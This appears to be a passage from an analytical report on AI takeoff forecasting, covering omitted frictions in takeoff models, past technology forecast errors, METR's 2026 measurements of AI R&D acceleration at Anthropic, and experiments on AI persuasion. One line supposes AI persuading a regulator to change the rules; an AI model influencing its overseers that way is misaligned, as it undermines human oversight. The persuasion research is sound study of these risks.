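Takeoff models leave out many factors besides reorganisation costs, and not all of them slow takeoff. The table covers Davidson's 2023 model, GATE, Davidson and Houlden's model of a software intelligence explosion, and the AI Futures Project's model from *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). That last model estimates the time from AI that can do all of a company's coding to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at nearly every cognitive task.

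| Omitted factor | Makes takeoff | Acts on | Left out of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow adoption across the economy | Slower, unless later AI spreads sooner | Impact | Davidson, GATE |
| Cost of reorganising firms | Slower at first | Impact | GATE, and partly Davidson |
| Robots for physical work | Slower | Impact | GATE |
| Market power | Slower | Impact | GATE |
| Slow movement of displaced workers | Slower | Both | Davidson, GATE by default |
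| Regulation and deliberate pauses | Slower | Both | All four |
| Delays in using AI for AI research | Slower | Capability | Davidson, Davidson and Houlden |
| Minimum time for each generation of AI | Slower | Capability | Davidson, Davidson and Houlden's main version |
| Collecting data | Slower or faster | Capability | Davidson, GATE, AI Futures |
| Sudden jumps or new ways of building AI | Faster | Capability | Davidson, Davidson and Houlden |
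| AI directly speeding up AI research | Faster | Capability | GATE |
| Growth in the stock of chips | Faster | Capability | Davidson and Houlden |
| AI designing and building chips | Faster | Capability | Davidson and Houlden, AI Futures |
| AI-driven invention outside the AI industry | Faster | Impact | Davidson, GATE |

The table has more frictions than accelerants, but their net effect depends on their sizes and on how they combine. Modellers can't find that effect by varying their parameters because, as *GATE* acknowledges, trying a range of values can't fully make up for processes missing from the equations.

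### Slowdowns that multiply and delays that overlap

Two slowdowns multiply when one acts on work that the other has already slowed. Suppose safety checks make each experiment take 1.3 times as long, and poor data means researchers need 1.2 times as many experiments. The research then takes 1.56 times as long. Five slowdowns that multiply in this way, each adding 20% to the time, make it take about 2.5 times as long.

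When two delays happen at the same time, only the longer one counts, so separate reasons to expect delay don't necessarily multiply. Kannegieter's review of Davidson's model offers five independent arguments for later arrival dates, and each could be sound even if some of the delays they describe overlap. A company that waits 18 months for chips and spends 12 of those months training its staff is ready after 18 months, and training them faster wouldn't make it ready sooner.

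*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) gives an extreme example. Moravec's paradox is that many physical skills are harder to automate than mathematics or logic, although people find them easier. In Bara's toy economy, replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computation as replacing an hour of cognitive work, and computing power grows by about 22% a year. AI can take over all cognitive work after 11.5 years and all physical work after 92. A regulation that delayed cognitive automation by ten years would leave the date of full automation unchanged. Slower growth in computing power would delay both, and if computing power tripled every year, full automation would take 17 years rather than 92.

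How omitted factors combine can matter as much as their size. For example, a model might give a headline takeoff duration of three years but omit three frictions that would individually make takeoff 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5 times as long. It might also omit two accelerants that would multiply the duration by 0.7 and 0.8.

| How the three frictions combine | Years with frictions only | Years with both accelerants |
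| --- | --- | --- |
| They multiply | 7.0 | 3.9 |
| They are separate delays, one after another | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| They run side by side | 4.5 | 2.5 |

Every row uses the same inputs, but the corrected duration is longer than the headline figure if the frictions multiply and shorter if they overlap.

Some slowdowns affect only part of the process. If software, chips and spending each contribute a third of the growth in effective compute, halving software growth makes takeoff 1.2 times as long, not twice as long. Halving chip growth as well makes it 1.5 times as long.

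Frictions can also overlap by applying to the same tasks. In Erdil and Besiroglu's analysis, safety problems and customers' preference for human workers both limit growth by leaving some tasks to people. With an elasticity of one half, if people keep a tenth of tasks and AI supplies unlimited amounts of the rest, output rises 100-fold. Suppose the law reserves a tenth of tasks for people, customers insist on people for a tenth, and AI is too unreliable to do a tenth. Output can still rise 100-fold if these are all the same tasks, but only 11-fold if they are all different, because people then keep 30% of tasks.

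When a milestone has alternative routes, the fastest one determines when AI companies reach it. If they can reach superintelligence either through better software or by building far more chips, an obstacle to one route causes little delay when the other is almost as fast. But if they need both, the timing depends on the slower one.

### Four kinds of friction in a feedback loop

In the examples so far, each friction has a fixed effect. When AI helps build better AI, a friction's effect can be small at first and large later.

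Suppose software efficiency doubles in six months, and each later doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. (The takeoff model behind *AI 2027* had about the same ratio for its own measure of progress.) The table shows how many months a given number of doublings takes with different frictions.

| Friction | 5 doublings | 10 doublings | 20 doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16.6 | 19.4 | 20.0 |
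| Everything takes 1.3 times as long | 21.6 | 25.3 | 26.0 |
| Each doubling takes an extra month | 21.6 | 29.4 | 40.0 |
| Each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last | 44.6 | 156 | 1,120 |
| Software can't improve beyond 8 doublings | 16.6 | Never | Never |

If omitted factors slow progress by a constant factor, every stage of takeoff takes proportionally longer. Takeoff still accelerates, and a modeller who knows the size of the slowdown can multiply the predicted duration by it to correct the forecast.

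Over the first five doublings, a fixed lag has the same effect as the constant slowdown, but it eventually doubles the total time. The twentieth doubling would take about five hours without the lag, so the lag accounts for nearly all of that doubling's time. Ord's minimum generation time is this kind of friction.

Erdil and Besiroglu derive a formula for a similar lag in an economy where investment adjusts gradually to changes in output. If output would grow at rate g without the lag, and T is the typical length of the lag in years, output actually grows at

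(−1 + √(1 + 4gT)) / (2T).

A two-year lag reduces growth of 3% a year only to 2.8%, but it reduces 30% to 21% and 300% to 100%. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a lag that cuts growth to about 62% of what it would have been, and conclude that they can safely ignore it because their other inputs are much less certain. Ignoring it is reasonable when asking whether growth reaches 30%, but not when a model predicts that output will double every few weeks.

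A change in the returns to software research can do much more than slow takeoff, because the loop no longer accelerates by itself once returns fall below one. If λ is one in the research equation, each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last when returns are about 2.1, and 1.2 times as long when they are about 0.8. That drop in returns raises the time needed for 20 doublings from under two years to 93.

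When the AI Futures Project replaced its *AI 2027* model, it added a large friction and a large accelerant together. The new model concentrates on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. With the median parameters in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last if taste were the only thing improving. But the new model also includes growth in computing power, which the old one left out. This is one reason it still gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old model's median.

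Feedback loops have broken down before. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) notes that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to two millennia of world population data and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. For most of that period, more people produced more ideas and food, which supported more people. The loop broke down when people became richer and chose to have fewer children, a change that no constant slowdown would have captured.

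A ceiling on software improvement affects the size of takeoff more than its early speed. The ceiling in the table makes no difference to the first five doublings. If progress instead slows gradually as it nears the ceiling, as in Davidson and Houlden's model, the ceiling has some effect earlier. A ceiling changes takeoff duration substantially only if it is near or below the final milestone. In the AI Futures Project's model, limits on intelligence usually have little effect on the time to superintelligence.

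It is often hard to tell which kind of friction an obstacle will be. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that limits on the growth of data may slow software progress. If data is expensive, research may take somewhat longer throughout. If every new generation of AI needs three months of fresh data, the shortage adds a fixed lag. If each improvement needs disproportionately more data than the last, the shortage lowers the returns to research. If useful data runs out, the shortage puts a ceiling on progress. A forecaster who knows only that data will be a problem can't tell whether to add a few months or expect no acceleration at all.

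For the same reason, a friction and an accelerant that cancel at one milestone may not cancel at the next. Suppose an accelerant makes each doubling take 0.7 times as long as it otherwise would but doesn't shorten the one-month lag. Over five doublings the two cancel almost exactly, and the total is again 16.6 months. Over 20 doublings the total is 34 months, compared with 20 without either factor. A modeller who checked only the first five doublings would conclude that both factors could be left out.

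### When one cause changes several frictions

Frictions often have common causes, so they tend to be strong or weak together. Erdil and Besiroglu consider the possibility that AI is worth less than growth models imply. Companies would then invest less in it, which would slow automation. Governments would give up less by regulating it, and developers might feel less urgency about making it safe. But if AI turned out to be extremely good at solving problems, it could help people get around several bottlenecks at once.

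Correlation between objections matters a lot when someone combines them. Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections to explosive growth. On their scale, five have a 10–33% chance of preventing it and four have a 1–10% chance. If we give each of the five a 20% chance and each of the four a 5% chance, and treat them all as independent, the chance that none of them prevents explosive growth is 0.8⁵ × 0.95⁴, or about 27%. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at about even, given AI that can do most or all tasks, partly because they think the objections are correlated. But their ranges are wide enough to allow even odds without correlation. With the lowest value for every objection, the independent calculation gives 57%.

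High economic stakes could weaken several frictions, since governments, companies and customers would all lose more by waiting. Erdil and Besiroglu liken AI regulation more to nuclear arms control, which hasn't stopped proliferation, than to the regulation of nuclear power. They also cite England's attempt to protect its industrial technology by banning the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery. Smugglers moved people, machines and blueprints abroad from the 1780s to the 1840s, and England eventually repealed the bans. This is better evidence that such controls leak than that they cause no delay. A rule that delayed AI by two years, which would matter little over a century, could extend a three-year takeoff to five years.

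Fear of AI could strengthen several frictions at once. After a serious and visible accident, legislators might restrict AI, customers might refuse to use it, and companies might require people to check everything it does. More capable AI is likely to raise both the economic stakes and fear, so it is hard to predict which effect will be larger.

Correlation between frictions makes extreme durations more likely. For example, the three frictions of 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5 might each have a 50% chance of occurring, and multiply when they occur together. If they are independent, there is a one in eight chance that takeoff lasts seven years and a one in eight chance that it lasts only three. If a single cause determines whether all three occur, each of those outcomes has a 50% chance. The average duration rises only from 4.7 years to 5.0.

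The simulations in Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy include some correlations. He assumes that if spending grows quickly in one area of AI, it will probably grow quickly in others. He thinks he made the correlations too strong, which exaggerates the extremes. But the simulations never draw a parameter value from outside the range he set, which understates the extremes.

Even the direction of a correlation can be disputed. In the AI Futures Project's model, the sooner AI arrives, the faster takeoff tends to be. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's developers, isn't sure this is right. If AI arrives later, companies will have far more computing power by then, and he thinks takeoff might be extremely fast as a result.

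### Do unknown omissions cancel?

Modellers can estimate the effects of the omissions they know about, but they also have to decide how to treat those they don't. One argument is that unknown factors are as likely to shorten takeoff as to lengthen it, so they should cancel on average. Erdil and Besiroglu reason similarly about errors in measuring GDP. They argue that if we can't predict the direction of the errors, we should spread out our expectations of measured growth. Anyone who was confident that statisticians would report explosive growth, or confident that they wouldn't, should become less confident.

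The obvious reply is that modellers leave out what is hard to model, rather than omitting factors at random, and frictions are usually harder to model than the forces that drive growth. A feedback loop from better AI to faster research can be written in one line of algebra, but nobody has a good equation for a licensing board or a manager who distrusts a new system. If modellers forget a step that takeoff requires, the real takeoff can only take longer than the modelled one.

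This reply seems right about institutions, but it doesn't cover everything that is hard to model. Nobody has a good equation for a discovery that makes current AI methods obsolete, or for AI that can persuade a regulator to change the rules. Modellers can forget things that would speed up takeoff as well as things that would slow it. Critics' lists of omissions don't settle the matter either, because a case for later dates wouldn't be expected to include arguments for earlier ones. Kannegieter's five arguments, for example, all favour later dates.

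The AI Futures Project's revision of its *AI 2027* model gives the reply some support. Its forecasters found that the original model left out diminishing returns to software research and the computing power that experiments need. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much early AI would help. After they corrected these problems and updated other inputs, the model's date for AI that outperforms a company's best programmers was up to five years later. Every major correction moved the date later. But this evidence concerns an arrival date, not the duration of takeoff, and progress in 2026 was faster than the rebuilt model had predicted.

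In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Eli Lifland, another of the developers, accepts that unknown limitations and mistakes probably make the real takeoff slower than modelled. But he thinks the known omissions that would speed takeoff up outweigh them. AI could automate chip design and production and much of the wider economy, and companies with huge amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. He therefore raised the chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within one year from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%.

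Most of the change in Lifland's forecast is at the slow end, because chip production offers another route if software progress alone isn't enough. The probability of a takeoff longer than three years falls from 57% to 40%. Adding an omitted factor can therefore narrow the range of outcomes. The rebuilt model, which includes growth in computing power, also gives less probability to both very fast and very slow takeoffs than the *AI 2027* model did.

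But if we don't know whether the omitted factors would lengthen or shorten takeoff, the range should get wider, even if their effects balance perfectly. Suppose a model predicts a three-year takeoff and leaves out ten independent factors, each equally likely to multiply the duration by 1.3 or divide it by 1.3. The median stays at three years, but the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile runs from about one year to 8.6 years, even though no single factor is large. Davidson's correction similarly left his median at about three years and extended the range at both ends.

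The average duration in this example also rises, to 4.2 years, so the model is biased towards fast takeoff even though the omitted factors cancel at the median. If a single cause pushed all ten factors in the same direction, takeoff would last either less than three months or about 41 years, instead of the headline three years.

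## How idealised forecasts of past technologies and of AI have fared

Past forecasts give mixed evidence on whether forecasters usually overlook whatever slows a technology down, which would make most forecasts too fast. Forecasts of nuclear power and driverless cars were too fast, but forecasts of solar power and batteries were too slow for years, and AI forecasters have recently missed in both directions.

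Almost all of these forecasts give a date, a quantity or a price rather than the time between two milestones, so their errors are only indirect evidence about takeoff duration.

### Nuclear power and driverless cars

In 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, forecast 40 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1980. Capacity actually reached about 52 gigawatts. But utilities began ordering reactors in large numbers in the mid-1960s, and by 1967 the commission had raised its 1980 forecast to between 120 and 170 gigawatts, two to three times the eventual figure. By the early 1970s it expected about a thousand reactors by 2000, when there were in fact 104.

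Cost estimates were also far too low. In *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008), CBO reported that 75 reactors US utilities started building between 1966 and 1977 cost, on average, about three times the original estimate, even excluding interest.

Regulation and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which people often blame for the shortfall in reactors, both contributed to it, but orders had collapsed before the accident. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, partly because growth in electricity use fell from about 7% a year to less than half that after the 1973 oil crisis. A forecaster who allowed for slow construction and strict regulators would still have predicted far too many reactors.

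Driverless cars arrived a few years late. In September 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to ride in them within five years. Waymo, which began as a Google project, opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix eight years later, in October 2020.

Forecasts of how many people would use the cars did much worse. In 2016 John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, expected driverless cars to provide most of its rides within five years, but in 2021 they provided almost none. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Its first paid robotaxi service began in June 2025, with a few cars in Austin and an employee in each.

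In February 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. Even a million a week would be well under 0.1% of Americans' car trips. The capability came about three years late, while mass use is already five years late by Zimmer's forecast and could easily be decades late.

### Solar power and batteries

*Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from the large models that climate researchers use to compare energy policies. The projected fall averaged 2.6% a year and never exceeded 6%, while costs actually fell by 15% a year.

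The average projection implied that the cost of solar power would fall by 2.6% a year, or 23% over ten years. It fell by 15% a year, or 80% over ten years, so solar power in 2020 cost about a quarter of what the average projection implied.

This is partly because modellers had added frictions. Way and colleagues point out that many models set a minimum cost for solar power and limited how fast it could grow. Actual costs then fell below several of those minimums. Epoch's developers worried that they might keep adding frictions to GATE until its results looked plausible, and the solar forecasts show that adding frictions can make a forecast worse.

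Battery price forecasts erred in the same direction but by less. In 2012 the consultancy McKinsey expected an electric car's battery pack to cost about $200 per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and $160 in 2025. According to BloombergNEF's annual survey, the average price was $137 in 2020 and $108 in 2025, about a third below McKinsey's forecast in both years.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, made the best-known error when it underestimated the growth of solar power. The main scenario in its 2009 *World Energy Outlook* projected that global solar capacity would reach 244 gigawatts in 2030, a level the world passed in 2016. Auke Hoekstra, a Dutch energy researcher, later compared successive editions with what happened and found that each one projected roughly flat annual installations, even though installations rose every year.

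The IEA replied to critics that its scenarios are not forecasts. Its 2009 scenario assumed that governments would adopt no new policies, but several then subsidised solar power heavily. This defence has merit, and we can roughly test it by adjusting for the failed assumption, as CBO does when it tests its budget projections.

New policies probably explain much of the error in projections of solar costs, but not all of it. Suppose a forecaster had known in 2010 how much solar capacity the world would build by 2020, and had applied the common estimate that each doubling of capacity cuts costs by about 20%. Capacity grew from about 40 to 710 gigawatts, or just over four doublings, so the forecaster would have predicted a fall of about 60%. Costs actually fell by 80%, to half the predicted level.

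If governments keep adding subsidies, a scenario that always assumes they will stop will be too slow every time it is used as a prediction. After several misses in the same direction, anyone using the IEA's main scenario this way should have expected it to be too slow again.

The size of the errors varies enormously, even within one technology:

| Forecast | Outcome | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1962: 40 GW of US nuclear power in 1980 | 52 GW | Slightly too slow |
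| 1967: 120–170 GW of US nuclear power in 1980 | 52 GW | Two to three times too high |
| Early 1970s: 1,000 US reactors in 2000 | 104 | About ten times too high |
| 2012: driverless rides for the public within five years | Eight years | Three years too early |
| 2016: most Lyft rides driverless within five years | Almost none | Already at least five years too early |
| 2009: 244 GW of solar power in 2030 | Reached in 2016 | 14 years too late |
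| Solar costs to fall by 23% from 2010 to 2020 | 80% | Actual cost a quarter of the projection |
| 2012: batteries at $200 per kWh in 2020 | $137 | Price about a third lower |

### What separates the fast misses from the slow ones

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, has the best data on one possible explanation. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and Dan Gardner draw on a database of more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries. Only 8.5% finished on time and within budget. Costs overran by an average of 120% for nuclear power plants, 73% for IT projects and 1% for solar farms.

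Flyvbjerg thinks the main difference is modularity. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical factory-made panels, so builders learn from each one and a mistake affects little else. A nuclear plant is one enormous object that workers assemble on site over many years, and a problem with one part can stop work on the rest.

This fits nuclear and solar power well, but driverless cars are a harder case. Factories make the cars in large numbers, and every car can run the same software, but expanding to each new city still requires testing, permission, depots and staff. Although the product is modular, its introduction is only partly so, and the same may be true of many uses of AI.

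Regulation explains only some of the gap between forecasts and outcomes. Arizona welcomed driverless cars, but Waymo opened its service to the public there only in 2020, because the cars weren't good enough earlier. Government policy can also speed up adoption. Solar power spread faster than the IEA expected, largely because governments paid people to install it.

Nuclear plants cost much more than forecast and fewer were built, while solar panels cost much less and more were installed, so we can't say that forecasts generally underestimate how fast costs fall and overestimate how fast adoption grows. Cheaper solar panels led more people to buy them, and larger sales made the panels cheaper still. In the US nuclear industry, later plants mostly cost more than earlier ones, so building more plants didn't produce savings that could encourage further construction.

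The best guide seems to be whether the forecaster had a measured trend to work from. Solar costs had been falling for decades, but modellers assumed the fall would soon slow. The nuclear forecasts of the 1960s relied on prices manufacturers had offered for plants nobody had built yet. Zimmer and Musk, who also had a commercial interest in the technology, were extrapolating from prototypes.

Modellers can forecast AI benchmark scores and spending from trends that go back years. They have no trend for how fast firms reorganise around AI that can do most cognitive work, because no such AI exists yet. The closest substitute is electrification, whose history supports quite different estimates of how long reorganisation takes.

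### How famous failures distort the record

People remember striking failures, so a list of well-known forecasts overrepresents them. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, made the most quoted nuclear forecast in a 1954 speech, when he said electricity would become "too cheap to meter". He gave no price and no firm date, and historians disagree about whether he had nuclear fusion in mind. Few people quote the commission's low forecast for 1980, although it is much easier to check.

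A fairer test uses a list of forecasts written before the outcomes were known. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Richard Albright (2002) had a panel of experts grade the list. The experts judged fewer than half of the forecasts correct overall, but about 80% of those on computers and communications. Albright attributed the higher accuracy in that field to sustained trends in the cost and performance of computing.

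That is encouraging for forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but it comes from a single list. The list also includes only innovations that Kahn and Wiener expected, so grading it can show how many failed to arrive in time but not how many important ones they missed.

Flyvbjerg's database has less of this problem because it includes thousands of ordinary projects. But it compares each project with the plan that won approval, and promoters have reason to make such plans look cheap and quick. Most people who build takeoff models aren't asking anyone to approve a budget, so their errors may be smaller or in a different direction.

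### From *What 2026 Looks Like* to 2027

In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that his predictions about the technology were "eerily accurate", but those about its social effects were mostly wrong, even in direction. He had expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to do much more than they have to divide the internet into hostile political camps. They report that he conceded this in a podcast discussion with one of them.

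Allowing for slow adoption can correct a forecast that has the right effects arriving too early, but it doesn't help if other effects happen instead. Narayanan and Kapoor note, for example, that chatbot companions and the psychological harm some of them cause took most observers by surprise.

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress in its first year than actually occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, but this figure depends on averaging over categories of predictions. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. They calculated that if progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff from full automation of coding to superintelligence, which takes a year in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This is one of the few error estimates that apply to the length of a takeoff,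 though nobody can yet check it against a real one.

The group's dates have moved a lot since then:

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Artificial general intelligence | 2027 is the most likely year, with medians somewhat later |
| December 2025 | AI that can replace a company's programmers | Kokotajlo's median is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | AI that can replace a company's programmers | Kokotajlo's median is mid-2028 |
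| August 2026 | AI that can replace a company's best AI researchers | Kokotajlo gives even odds before 2029 |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace a company's best AI researchers | All the forecasters expect it in 2027 |

The milestones differ, so only some of these rows are directly comparable. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that between December and April, Kokotajlo's date for AI that can replace programmers moved forward by more than a year, and Lifland's by a similar amount.

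Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their dates little in August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but they changed their method a lot. They had been using the length of task AI can complete to predict when coding would be automated. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work. They explain that nobody knew what task length would be enough to replace a company's programmers, and that people disagreed strongly about whether the trend in task length would itself speed up.

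The largest change came in November, when METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by as much as the *AI 2027* scenario showed for five months later. They then used several methods to estimate when AI will be able to replace the best researchers. If recent progress continues without further speed-up, this will probably happen by the end of 2027. Extrapolating programmers' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. When they keep only the runs of their model that match the current speed-up, the median is February 2027, but it moves later if the runs must also match a smaller speed-up in May.

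They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

A forecaster who can predict the direction of the next revision should revise the forecast now. The group's dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier three times in 2026. Three revisions in the same direction are a slight sign that the forecasters respond too slowly to new evidence. But the direction of the next revision would be hard to predict, as it should be in a reasonable series of forecasts.

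### METR's measurements of AI in 2026

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, most of them in software. They then fit a curve to each AI system's success rate as tasks get longer, and find the task length at which the curve falls to 50%. The time a person takes is used as a measure of the task's difficulty, and AI usually finishes much faster than a person.

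In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added harder tasks and found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

We can check this against older trends. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at 210 days over the long run and 135 days in 2025. Extrapolating from GPT-5 gives a horizon of about 11 hours for November 2026 at the long-run rate and about 25 hours at the 2025 rate. So progress was much faster than the long-run trend but close to the 2025 trend. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks, and it had warned that its older set couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

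Forecasters can misjudge their own errors. *i underestimated ai capabilities again* describes a median forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours early in the year, the forecaster concluded that the forecast was too low. Nine months later the best figure was 27 hours, close to the original forecast.

Greenblatt had erred in the other direction. Early in 2025 he saw fairly good arguments for very fast progress, which might have produced an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was less than a third of that, a gap that would take about eight months to close at 2025's pace.

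The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by more than a factor of two in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also shows that equal multiples are not equally hard, since going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Anyone who measures progress in doublings might therefore mistake a run of easy doublings for acceleration.

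AI did worse on tasks that need judgment. In METR's November tests, models designed new evaluations of AI, but METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments.

Horizons may be much shorter in real work, too. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares predictions based on benchmarks with data from inside AI companies, using an 80% success rate instead of 50%. The predicted horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured in its own research and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027* were more than 100 times as long as either company's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark-based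 predictions or *AI 2027* imply.

This is strong evidence that a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do 27 hours of a researcher's job. It is weaker evidence against rapid acceleration, because a researcher can hand AI dozens of short tasks a day, which could speed up progress a lot before AI can do a long project alone.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR tried to measure that acceleration directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on models, computing power and staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

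When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that faster growth in computing power for training doesn't explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, but thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025.

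Outsiders can't check much of this. According to a note at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and describe roughly what was redacted. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

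The redactions also cover Anthropic's analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He thinks METR's full case is stronger than the part it has made public. He may be right, but readers would most want to test METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck will prevent further acceleration over the next year. For now, believing that finding means trusting METR's judgment of evidence that few others have seen.

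Several well-informed people had expected less. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. But Anthropic had estimated a factor of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's assessment, so people inside the company were less surprised.

How wrong Greenblatt was depends on which of METR's figures is right. If total progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration (counted in doublings), AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7, well above his range. If the all-developer figure of 1.4 is right, the same calculation gives about 1.3, the top of his range. METR's assessment therefore makes it likely, but not certain, that forecasters underestimated the pace of progress in 2026.

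Anthropic itself may have been slow to see the change. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold that Anthropic had set for AI's effect on research.

Davidson, who built some of the models that critics consider too fast, writes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that AI is already much better at AI research than he had realised, and is improving faster. He greatly changed his forecast of when AI will automate all AI research, but only moderately changed his view on whether an explosion will follow. In his view, roughly doubling the pace of progress with extra AI labour rules out strong versions of the claim that the computing power needed for experiments limits progress, though it could still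 become a bottleneck later.

### Persuasion as a test of the sceptics

Narayanan and Kapoor made the testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others "to act against their own self-interest". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they repeat that the comparison should be with trained people, particularly teams, and especially teams with simple automated tools.

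Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, AI or a person tried to change someone's view of a policy by exchanging written messages. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. No individual persuader in the first two experiments did better than AI on average.

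AI had the advantage because it wrote more and wrote faster. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. After the debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have said in their place, it still beat them by 4.1 points. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

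In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

These experiments don't test exactly what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. People can change their minds about a policy without acting on it or going against their own interest. Giving to charity is an act that costs money, but the amount was tiny and many people are glad to give to children in need. The human persuaders also worked alone, without automated tools during the conversation. A team with software to suggest facts might have matched the AI's speed.

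The results still count against the two sceptics. Persuasion was one of only two tasks they chose to illustrate their view that few real-world tasks let AI far outperform people as it does in chess. AI then beat world-class debaters at a closely related task, largely because it was faster. Their exact prediction could still come true, but it seems less likely than it did in 2025.

They have done better on real-world effects. Months after the conversations, AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on giving was no longer detectable. Hackenburg and colleagues add that conversations that long (a median of 14 minutes) are hard to arrange with people who aren't paid to take part. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks persuasive ability may be hard to turn into influence.

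In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) looked for signs that campaigns or intelligence agencies were using AI to change minds on a large scale, and found none. He sees this as a warning about AI research too, because good results in a controlled study may not carry over to work that is hard to evaluate. But a lasting change of one or two points in opinion would be difficult to notice in an election, so AI persuasion could still be having a small effect.

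Narayanan and Kapoor's record on AI self-improvement looks weaker. In 2025 they wrote that AI researchers were "nowhere close" to AI that improves itself. People still direct the research at Anthropic, so what METR describes isn't full self-improvement. But if AI has sped up progress by even a third, self-improving AI is closer than they suggested.

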